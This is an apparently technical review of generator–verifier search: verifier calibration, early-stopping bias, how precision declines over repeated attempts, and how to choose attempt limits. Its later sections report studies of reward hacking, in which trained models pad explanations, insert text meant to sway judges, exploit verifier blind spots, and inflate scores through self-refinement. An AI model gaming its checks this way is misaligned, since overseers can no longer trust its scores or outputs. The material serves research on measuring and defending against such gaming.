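Developers usually test calibration over all of a verifier's scores, but threshold stopping depends only on the highest ones. Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 outputs. It scores 990 of them accurately, all below the threshold, and gives the other 10 a score of 0.95, though only 5 of those are correct. The standard summary, expected calibration error, groups outputs by score, takes the gap between average score and share correct in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Here it is

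0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × |0.95 − 0.50| = 0.0045.

Half of the stops are wrong, even though the verifier looks excellent. Its many accurate low scores never end a search, so they can't offset the errors among the high scores.

Some metrics give the top scores more weight. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an error metric that weights every score range equally, however few outputs it contains. With ten occupied ranges, the error in the example would be 0.045, which is ten times larger but still small. It also reports a metric that penalises only overestimates, which is closer to what matters here but still averages over outputs that never pass. To assess wrong stops, a developer needs the gap among passing outputs alone, which is 0.45 in the example.

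Calibration also has to hold for the kind of outputs that the search will select from. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment can raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard method fits a model to past placements, then uses that model both to choose new placements and to estimate their benefit. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of about 60%. A model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data can still produce such false gains, because small biases in its predictions grow when a new policy makes different choices from those in the data.

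Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, found a milder version with language models. Balaji set thresholds using ordinary outputs on school-level mathematics problems, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted outputs below a target. When the verifier instead received the highest-scoring of 32 outputs per problem, the error rate rose from 0.78–0.92 times the target to 1.12–1.52 times the target in three of four combinations of model and verifier, and stayed at about 0.7 times the target in the fourth. When Balaji applied the thresholds to a different set of questions, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new questions were harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where they were easier.

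Threshold stopping with independent draws avoids the first of these two problems because the candidates are ordinary outputs of the generator. A developer can check the verifier's calibration on a random sample of the generator's outputs on the same problems and apply the result to accepted outputs, provided the sample includes enough high scores.

### How calibrated are the top scores?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the highest scores of untrained judges were often far from calibrated. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B to rate solutions from 0 to 10, where 10 means high confidence that the solution is correct. Most ratings were 10, but only about half of the solutions were correct, whatever the rating. A search that required a 10 from this judge would have gained almost nothing from it. After they trained the model with a reward that penalized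 confident mistakes, its ratings spread out over the scale, and the share of correct solutions rose with the rating, close to what perfect calibration would give.

Other studies measured how confident judges were in their own verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the confidence of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o clustered between 90% and 100%, well above their accuracy. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was between 39 and 47 percentage points, depending on how the researchers obtained the confidence figure. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models rating the relevance of passages to a query overrated them much more often than they underrated them. On yes-or-no judgements, every model's confidence averaged over 95% for both false and correct acceptances. Requiring higher confidence would therefore do little to filter out false acceptances.

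Trained verifiers can have the same bias. Process reward models estimate, from a partly finished solution, how likely the generator is to reach the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that their errors were mostly overestimates, especially with weaker generators and on harder competition problems. One reason is that these models give the same estimate whichever generator will finish the solution, so they overestimate the weak ones' chances. Further training for calibration brought the average error close to zero.

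The judges in these studies are small or no longer current, so the figures may not apply to today's best models. Garg and colleagues and *Know What You Don't Know* show that training can fix much of the problem, at least on outputs like those used for training.

### Clinical trials that stop early

The same bias has been measured in clinical trials. Researchers often look at the results before a trial is complete, and may stop early if the treatment already seems clearly beneficial. The estimate at that point is the true effect plus chance error, and error in the treatment's favor makes stopping more likely, so trials stopped early tend to overstate the benefit. Unlike threshold stopping, which draws new candidates, a trial keeps measuring one treatment, so each additional look is another opportunity for a lucky result to end the trial.

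*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions but did not stop early. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. At that ratio, if the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would typically show 43%. A treatment with no effect would appear to reduce risk by 29% in the stopped trials. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no statistically significant benefit.

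The bias was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events (such as deaths or heart attacks), where chance errors are larger. After accounting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that having a formal statistical rule for when to stop made no difference to the bias. Such rules limit how often a trial stops for a treatment that doesn't work, but they do not correct the estimated effect when a trial stops.

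The size of the bias is open to dispute, because leaving out the stopped trials also distorts the comparison. The remaining trials had no early lucky run, so their results may be slightly too pessimistic. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85. That figure probably understates the bias, because the stopped trials are on both sides of the comparison.

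## Should an answer accepted after many attempts be trusted less?

Suppose a search returns an answer on its tenth attempt, after nine rejections. Usually the user doesn't know how hard the problem is, and the rejections are then a reason to trust the answer less. They suggest that the problem is hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are more often wrong. If the user already knows the problem's base rate and the verifier's error rates, the rejections add no information, because stop precision on a single problem is the same at every attempt.

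### How rejections change the odds

Suppose half the problems in a set are moderately hard (π = 0.2) and half are very hard (π = 0.02), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones on both kinds. On a moderately hard problem, 26% of outputs pass, and 69% of those are correct. On a very hard problem, 11.6% pass, and only 16% of those are correct. Searches on the moderately hard problems tend to end sooner, so the longer a search has been running, the more likely it is that its problem is very hard.

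| Attempt | Searches that get this far | Share of these on very hard problems | Precision of stops at this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 81% | 54% | 51% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% | 48% |
| 5 | 46% | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 20% | 83% | 32% |
| 20 | 5% | 97% | 19% |

The chance of nine rejections in a row is 0.74⁹ = 0.067 on a moderately hard problem and 0.884⁹ = 0.330 on a very hard one. Multiplying each by the chance that the next draw is correct and passes (0.18 and 0.018) and adding the products gives 0.018. The same calculation with the chance that the next draw passes at all (0.26 and 0.116) gives 0.056. An answer accepted on the tenth attempt therefore has a 0.018/0.056 = 32% chance of being correct.

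The verifier is no worse at the tenth attempt than at the first, but the average base rate of the problems still without an accepted answer has fallen from 11% to 5%. To keep precision at 53% on the tenth attempt, the ratio T/F would have to be 21 instead of 9.

### Why a check on single draws is too optimistic

Suppose a developer tests this verifier by drawing one output per problem and using an oracle to check those that pass, and 53% of them are correct. The developer then deploys the system and lets every search run until it stops, and only 42% of the returned answers are correct.

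The test and deployment use the same verifier and problems, but weight the problems differently. In the test, the moderately hard problems supply more than two thirds of the accepted outputs because their outputs pass more often. In deployment, every problem supplies one accepted answer, so overall precision is the plain average of 69% and 16%. Limiting each search to ten attempts raises overall precision to 46%, because some searches on very hard problems then end without an answer. The developer could have predicted these figures by sampling each test problem many times, estimating the precision for each one, and weighting it by how often a search on that problem would return an answer.

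Iyengar measured how much this kind of pooling worsens forecasts on SWE-Bench Verified, where a model scored code patches written by an agent. Forecasts that used one pair of error rates for all issues missed the true success rate by 5.4 percentage points on average. Letting the rates vary by issue cut the error to 2.7 points.

The gap is widest when there are some problems the generator cannot solve (π = 0), where every stop is wrong. If the verifier accepts 10% of incorrect outputs, the chance of a wrong stop on such a problem within ten draws is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and with no attempt limit it is certain. As *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out, a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when a search keeps reusing it.

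In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how to collect training examples in mathematics, using a verifier that compares a response's final answer with an answer key. They deliberately made 20% of the problems in effect unsolvable by replacing the key with 0, so that the verifier would accept only responses ending in 0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched a corrupted key 4.3% of the time with two draws per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If the draws were independent, the two-draw rate would imply 30% for 16 draws, so the increase is about what repetition alone would produce.

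Problems that a generator almost never solves are common. In Iyengar's data, an average of 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems were correct. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. This also happens with stronger systems on harder tasks. All 175 coding agents whose results Iyengar collected failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified.

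### When a late acceptance is no worse, or better

The mixed example used a verifier that was equally lenient on every problem. If the verifier is stricter on the hard ones, the decline shrinks. With a false-accept rate of about 0.8% on the very hard problems, their stop precision would also be 69%, and the attempt number would not help a user judge whether an accepted answer is correct. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that the model that scored patches was somewhat more lenient on easy issues.

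The pattern reverses if problems differ mainly in how well the verifier works on them, and answers accepted early are then less reliable than those accepted late. Suppose π is 0.2 on every problem, but half of the problems have good tests that accept 10% of incorrect outputs, and half have poor tests that accept 60%. Searches on the poorly tested problems end quickly, mostly with a wrong answer. Precision rises from 39% at the first attempt to 69% at the tenth, because almost all the searches still running by then are on well-tested problems.

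Real problem sets vary in both ways. Iyengar found that the public tests for most CodeContests programming problems accepted no incorrect programs, but the tests for a few problems accepted many. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the effect for a given verifier and set of problems.

### Resampling against weak tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues tested how much resampling can improve a weak model when the verifier is a small set of unit tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that each come with a few tests. The original tests served as the verifier. The oracle was the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two collections to which other researchers had added many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and dropped tasks where the two sets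 of tests contradicted each other. For each model, they calculated how often a solution that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted. The relationship was nearly linear and held across several model families. The share of accepted solutions that were correct, averaged over tasks, is also the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts. For several of the weaker models, this ceiling was lower than the accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, with a single attempt and no verifier. The ceilings of the weakest models are uncertain, however, because these models never produced a passing solution for some tasks. Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each.

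Most of the effect came from badly tested tasks. Stroebl and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks where fewer than 90% of accepted solutions were correct, and the gap between strong and weak models widened. These tasks made up nearly half of HumanEval and 40% of MBPP. They also read ten of the wrong solutions that had passed. One was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. Accepted but incorrect solutions were also less readable than correct ones, breaking requested rules about naming, comments and line length more often.

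Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is one minus the stop precision, whereas F is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The two can move in opposite directions, and they did across the 17 models for which Stroebl and colleagues released HumanEval samples. Iyengar calculated F from those samples and found that it rose almost perfectly in step with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A wrong solution from GPT-4o was therefore about 20 times as likely to pass the tests as one from Vicuna-7B.

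Stronger models still had higher precision because they wrote far fewer wrong solutions. If the tests accept every correct solution, a weak model with π = 0.1 and F = 1.5% has a stop precision of 88%, while a strong one with π = 0.85 and F = 31% has 95%.

A strong generator's errors are also harder for model-based verifiers to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers and reports that strong generators tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, while weak ones contradict themselves, which is easier to spot. If the verifier gives a score, a developer can compensate by resetting the threshold for each generator, but unit tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's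 wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, they passed more often under only 9.

The share of wrong solutions among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to variation in task difficulty, since a typical language model solved most tasks either nearly every time or rarely. In their simple model of the process, which uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with a base rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a base rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of incorrect ones. One rejection therefore cuts the probability that a task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second cuts it to 3%. Precision falls from 84% at the first attempt to 58% at the second and 42% at the third.

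Stroebl and colleagues found, however, that the rise differs greatly between models. It was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command families, and they could find no intuitive reason for the difference. The reversal described above may explain this. If many of a model's quick passes come from badly tested tasks, its early acceptances are already poor, so there is less room for later ones to be worse.

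These models all date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. People wrote the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open whether tests written by a language model would give the same results.

### What human graders found

The HumanEval experiment used a larger set of tests to identify which accepted solutions were wrong. Rao and colleagues used human and language model graders instead. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight responses to each mathematics problem and compared the final answers with the answer key. They grouped the problems by how many responses it took to get both a pass and a failure, leaving out any problem that had already produced a pass at a smaller number. Three people with doctorates in mathematics graded 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group. The table gives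 the percentage of accepted responses that each grader marked wrong.

| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

All three graders found a higher error rate on problems that needed more attempts, and the rate roughly doubled from the first group to the last. But the first model marked about half as many responses wrong as the human experts did, and the second about a quarter as many. A developer who relied on either model to audit late acceptances would see the upward trend but greatly underestimate the error rate.

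Every response in the sample had matched the answer key, so a "wrong" response here usually still has the right final answer. The graders applied a stricter standard; model graders, for instance, were instructed to require sound reasoning and fail lucky guesses. Rao and colleagues give an example from another model, Llama, which was asked for the whole-number part of √2 and the reciprocal of the decimal part. One response lapsed into strings of unrelated words and then stated the expected 2.414. The key was also incomplete, because it gave only the second of the two values. The table's error rates are the relevant ones for someone who wants to learn from the reasoning or train a model on it, but they overstate the errors for someone who needs only the number.

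With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 28% and 35% could be. Only one expert graded each response, so how often two experts would agree is unknown. The first group also leaves out problems whose first two responses both passed. These are the easiest problems, so the error rate for quick acceptances in general is probably below 28%.

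Rao and colleagues argue that training on answers accepted after many attempts teaches a model to guess, but their results are mixed. They trained models to prefer accepted responses over rejected ones, drawing between 2 and 16 responses per problem to find pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with 16 draws than with 2, averaging 20.7% against 21.7% on five benchmarks, despite having three times as many training pairs. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with 16, at 57.8% against 56.7%.

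### When to give up

If late acceptances are less reliable, at some point it is better to return nothing. Where that point lies depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost L, and no answer be worth 0, and ignore the cost of computing for now. Write q for the probability that an answer accepted at the next attempt would be correct, given the rejections so far. Accepting it has an expected value of

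q − L(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). So the rule is to give up once q falls below L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, q must be at least 50%. If it does four times as much harm, q must be at least 80%.

On a single problem with known rates, this rule never sets a finite limit above zero on the number of attempts. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, shows that the expected gain from one more attempt has the same sign at every attempt, even if each attempt carries a fixed penalty, so the search should either continue until an answer is accepted or never start. In Emadi's example, π is 0.2, T is 0.9, F is 0.05, and a wrong answer loses five times as much as a right one gains. Precision is 82%, below the 83% needed to break even, so attempts lose value on average even without the penalty.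 A benchmark that scores both a wrong answer and no answer as zero does not show this loss, because more attempts can only raise the score.

A limit such as five or ten attempts makes sense only when difficulty is uncertain. In the mixed example with L = 1, precision is 53% at the first attempt, 51% at the second and 48% at the third, so the limit should be two attempts. This limit yields an average gain of 0.01 per problem, while continuing every search until an answer is accepted yields an average loss of 0.15. At L = 0.5 the limit should be nine attempts, and at L = 2 the search should not begin.

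Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits with real samples. They took 200 solutions per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and recorded the average reward for each attempt limit when the penalty for a wrong solution was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the value of a correct one. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they report, from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families, even with free computing. Models whose error rate rose more slowly had much higher best limits when the penalty was low. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. They give no evidence on how large the penalty is in any real application, but note that it could be far above 1 where a bug might become a security hole.

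To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how q changes with the attempt number. They can measure this directly by running searches on problems with an oracle, grouping the stops by attempt number, and recording the share correct in each group. Late stops are rare (in the mixed example, fewer than 3% of searches end at exactly the tenth attempt), so the later groups must each cover several attempts.

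Without such data, a rough version of the rule follows from assumptions that Rao and colleagues use to prove that later acceptances are more often wrong. They assume that every base rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the verifier accepts all correct outputs. The probability that the first k − 1 draws are all incorrect and rejected is then [(1 − π)(1 − F)]ᵏ⁻¹. Averaging over all values of π gives the chance of each kind of stop at attempt k:

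wrong stop: F(1 − F)ᵏ⁻¹ / (k + 1)

correct stop: (1 − F)ᵏ⁻¹ / (k(k + 1))

Dividing the first by the second gives kF, so the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are the attempt number multiplied by the false-accept rate. With F = 0.1, the odds are 1 to 10 at the first attempt and 1 to 1 at the tenth. Giving up once these odds exceed 1/L means making at most 1/(LF) attempts. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 4), the limit is two attempts when F = 0.1 and 25 when F = 0.01.

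This shortcut allows too many attempts when hard problems are common. In the mixed example with L = 1, it gives a limit of ten attempts instead of the correct two, because it assumes an average base rate of 50% when the true average is 11%. For hard problem sets, it is better used as an upper bound than as a target.

If computing costs money, the search should continue only while the chance that the next draw passes, multiplied by the expected value of accepting it, exceeds the cost of a draw. If precision does not fall steadily with more attempts, as when quick passes come from poor tests, a developer should compare the total value at each possible limit on attempts, since an unprofitable first attempt may lead to profitable later ones. None of these rules guarantees a particular error rate, which requires a formal statistical procedure.

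The choice of oracle can matter more than any of these refinements. For problems that took Qwen3-8B five to eight attempts, the human experts judged 51% of accepted responses to be sound. At that rate, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong one is at most about equal to the benefit of a right one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged 87% to be sound, which would justify accepting answers even if the harm from a wrong one were nearly seven times the benefit of a right one.

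## What happens when outputs are produced to please the verifier?

The formula for stop precision needs a false-accept rate F measured on outputs like those the search will draw. A rate measured on other outputs can be far too low if the generator tends to make mistakes that the verifier accepts. This can happen when the two models belong to the same family and make similar mistakes, when training rewarded the generator for passing this verifier or a similar one, or when the generator revises its outputs to satisfy the verifier's comments.

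The table shows what a higher F does to the running example (π = 0.2, T = 0.9).

| F | Stop precision | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 43% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.1 |

When F is 30%, the generator would have to be correct on 43% of draws, instead of 20%, to bring precision back to 69%. Searches also get shorter as F rises, so a developer who sees only the verifier's decisions could mistake the drop in precision for progress.

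F can rise without any change in the verifier, because F is an average over the generator's mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts only 5% of ordinary mistakes but has a *blind spot*, a class of incorrect outputs that it accepts 95% of the time. If one mistake in 18 falls in the blind spot, F is 10%. If five in 18 do, F is 30%. A test on another model's outputs, or on this model's outputs before training or revision, measures F for the wrong mix of mistakes.

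*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in training and found that almost all the error rates came from fixed sets of outputs. Even if nothing pushes the generator to please the verifier, F can rise as the generator gets stronger, as it did on HumanEval. In one study they cite, F rose from 32% to 83%.

### When the generator and verifier are related

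Language models tend to be lenient towards solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues compared how 37 models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of unrelated models. Verifiers that were good at solving the problems had higher false-accept rates on their own and related models' answers, but slightly lower rates on unrelated models' answers. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families.

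Models trained to reason at length gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest the reason is that these models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A mistake that survives the first check will probably survive a second one by the same model.

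A model may have a high false-accept rate on its own answers because it is biased towards them, because it is lenient with all answers, or because its mistakes are hard for any verifier to catch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) controls for the last two explanations in a study of medical image questions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on advanced mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions. A bias towards its own answers could explain Gemini's result but not GPT-5's, and Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to find.

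When the generator and verifier come from the same family, F is higher from the start, but the draws are still independent, so the precision formula still works as long as the developer measures F for that pair.

### When training rewards passing

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some high-scoring outputs are incorrect ones that the verifier accepted.

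An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how far F can rise. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence by given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it gave a wrong answer that passed. Moya and colleagues first trained a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40% were wrong and would fail. If the model reproduced that mix, F started at 43%. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Since this verifier never rejects a correct answer, F had risen to 99%, and stop precision had fallen from about 50% to 2%.

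The hint made this verifier unusually easy to satisfy, so the size of the change is not typical. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a change in the same direction with language-model judges that had no answer key. Training raised the judge's false-accept rate while the generator's true accuracy stayed about the same.

One judge in that study was told to solve the problem itself and then compare answers. If it had settled on its own answer first and accepted only exact matches, it could have accepted a wrong answer only when its own was wrong too, so its false-accept rate could have been no higher than its own error rate, about 7%. The measured rate was 71.9%, so reading the generator's solution must have influenced the answer the judge was supposed to reach independently.

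A higher F does not always mean lower precision, because training can also raise the base rate. In Dorner and colleagues' ideal case, training makes the generator reproduce the results of threshold stopping. In the running example, all of its outputs would then pass and 69% would be correct, so F would rise from 10% to 100% while precision stayed at 69%.

Precision falls only if wrong outputs become a larger share of the accepted ones. Moya and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model in which training moves continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is one minus stop precision. It grows when the sum of two terms is positive:

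- *Hack bias* is the reinforcement that accepted errors receive because they are already part of the accepted outputs. It is never negative, and it increases with q if nothing else changes.
- *Correctness-to-hack leakage* is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs. It can be negative, and then it works against the bias.

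In the simplest case, with one output of each kind and a separate adjustable parameter for each, the sum is 2q − 1, so wrong outputs gain share only if they already make up more than half of those accepted. In larger models, changing the probability of one output also affects others, so wrong outputs can gain share at a lower q. In simulation, accuracy rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

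They also proved that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the verifier gives the same rewards whether the outputs it accepts are right or wrong. Outside checks do help. In the digit task, the model reached 95.2% accuracy when they audited a quarter of the accepted outputs and used the results to correct the training.

### Scores and true quality during training

Several studies have tracked a verifier's scores alongside a better measure of quality. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a verifier fine-tuned for mathematics did well on a fixed test set. When it supplied the rewards for training, its scores stayed close to those of GPT-4o, which served as the oracle, for about 450 steps. The scores then diverged, and the oracle's eventually fell steeply. Most of the outputs that fooled the verifier were meaningless text, which a test set of ordinary wrong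 answers would not have included.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without an answer key. The judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text meant to influence the judge. When an answer key supplied the rewards instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

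The judge's scores rose nearly as much on new problems as on the training problems, whereas rewards from the answer key rose much more on the training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge makes similar errors across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A generator trained this way would therefore raise F on problems it has never seen. Training a critic alongside the generator to argue against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. The critic needed a word limit because, without one, it too learned to win by exploiting the judge.

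Wrong answers that a verifier accepts can look like ordinary mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a case in which a small model wrote a fluent solution to a word problem but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and a stronger judge accepted it. Training on the judge's verdicts did not improve the small model's accuracy, whereas training on whether answers were actually correct improved it by about 5 percentage points.

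Only some verifier errors cause this kind of damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which factors determined each decision, so they could give each explanation a true score between 0 and 1. They then trained separate copies of the model against several flawed verifiers. One verifier checked only whether the listed factors were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. The copy trained against it learned to pad its lists, citing about eight factors when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

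Training against a language-model judge did no harm in the same experiment, because the judge ranked explanations in much the same order as the true score. Random scoring errors slowed learning but did not lead to padding. Gupta and Joshi also found in their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while the damaging errors are false acceptances that the generator can learn to trigger. In one experiment they describe, researchers built a verifier to accept any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accuracy did not collapse in this way when the flaw worked only half the time. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work in training.

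A stricter threshold during training reduces the number of wrong answers a model learns, but it also makes the model withhold correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that training on a judge's verdicts at the default threshold taught models 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the models then withheld answers to 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions that they could have answered correctly.

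### When the generator revises its output

A generator can also adapt to a verifier without training, by reading the verifier's comments and trying again. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had a language model revise each of 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the same model gave it scores and suggestions. Human graders with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

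When GPT-3.5 was both the writer and the judge, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and wider when both saw three rounds instead of one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

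Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay on its own, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore still judge these essays about as well as before, and the inflation came from the shared conversation. By contrast, if a model learns during training to exploit a judge's blind spot, a fresh copy of that judge would have the same blind spot.

More recent studies use longer loops and other tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) includes results from coding agents that repeatedly tried to improve a program's score on a test that was easy to run. After 10 steps, 26.4% of runs had raised that score without any real improvement, and after 100 steps, 57.8% had. The agents may have exploited the test, but selection could also contribute, because real improvements become harder to find while lucky measurements keep occurring.

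In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated system rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the system had the agent surround every explanation with boilerplate full of them. This raised the scores without adding substance. Similarly, the judge's developers tuned its instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code repositories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

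### Damage from rewriting

Revised answers can get worse even if the generator never learns to fit its answers to the verifier. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that mistakes in earlier drafts make similar mistakes more likely in later ones. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its answers, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas taking the most common answer among independent samples steadily improved accuracy. Such errors lower the base rate π, while fitting answers to the verifier raises F. Both reduce stop precision, but a better verifier cannot prevent a revision from making a correct answer wrong.

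Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied both problems together. In their loops, a verifier votes eight times on whether an answer is correct. The system then either returns the answer or asks a language model to repair it, for up to five rounds. They describe such a loop with four error rates:

- ρ₀ is the probability that a vote approves an incorrect answer, which is F for a single vote.
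- ρ₁ is the probability that a vote rejects a correct answer, which is 1 − T.
- α is the probability that a repair makes an incorrect answer correct.
- β is the probability that a repair makes a correct answer incorrect.

Their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, uses the votes to estimate the probability b that the current answer is correct. One more repair changes the expected chance of being correct by

(1 − b)α − bβ

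The first term is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and the second is the chance of spoiling a right one. They are equal at b = α/(α + β), so the rule is to repair when b is below that value and stop otherwise. The verifier's error rates affect the estimate of b but not this cutoff.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, as generator, verifier and repairer on school-level word problems. Wu and colleagues deliberately made repair harmful by changing numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of each problem, while the verifier saw the original. A repair then fixed 32% of incorrect answers and spoiled 79% of correct ones, which put the cutoff at 29%. On unaltered problems, a repair fixed 42% and spoiled 2%, which put the cutoff at 95%. An answer with a 75% chance of being correct should therefore be repaired again on the unaltered problems but not on the altered ones.

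The table shows the results on 500 altered problems.

| Stopping policy | Final answers correct | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most votes approve | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop at 85% approval | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

Demanding 85% approval did worse than accepting a simple majority because it sent more correct answers to be rewritten. With eight votes, an answer needs at least seven approvals to pass the 85% threshold. Each vote approves a correct answer about 82% of the time, so if the votes are independent, a correct answer is rejected 43% of the time. In a repair loop, a false rejection does more harm than adding a few extra draws, because the loop then rewrites the correct answer, and here four out of five such rewrites made the answer wrong.

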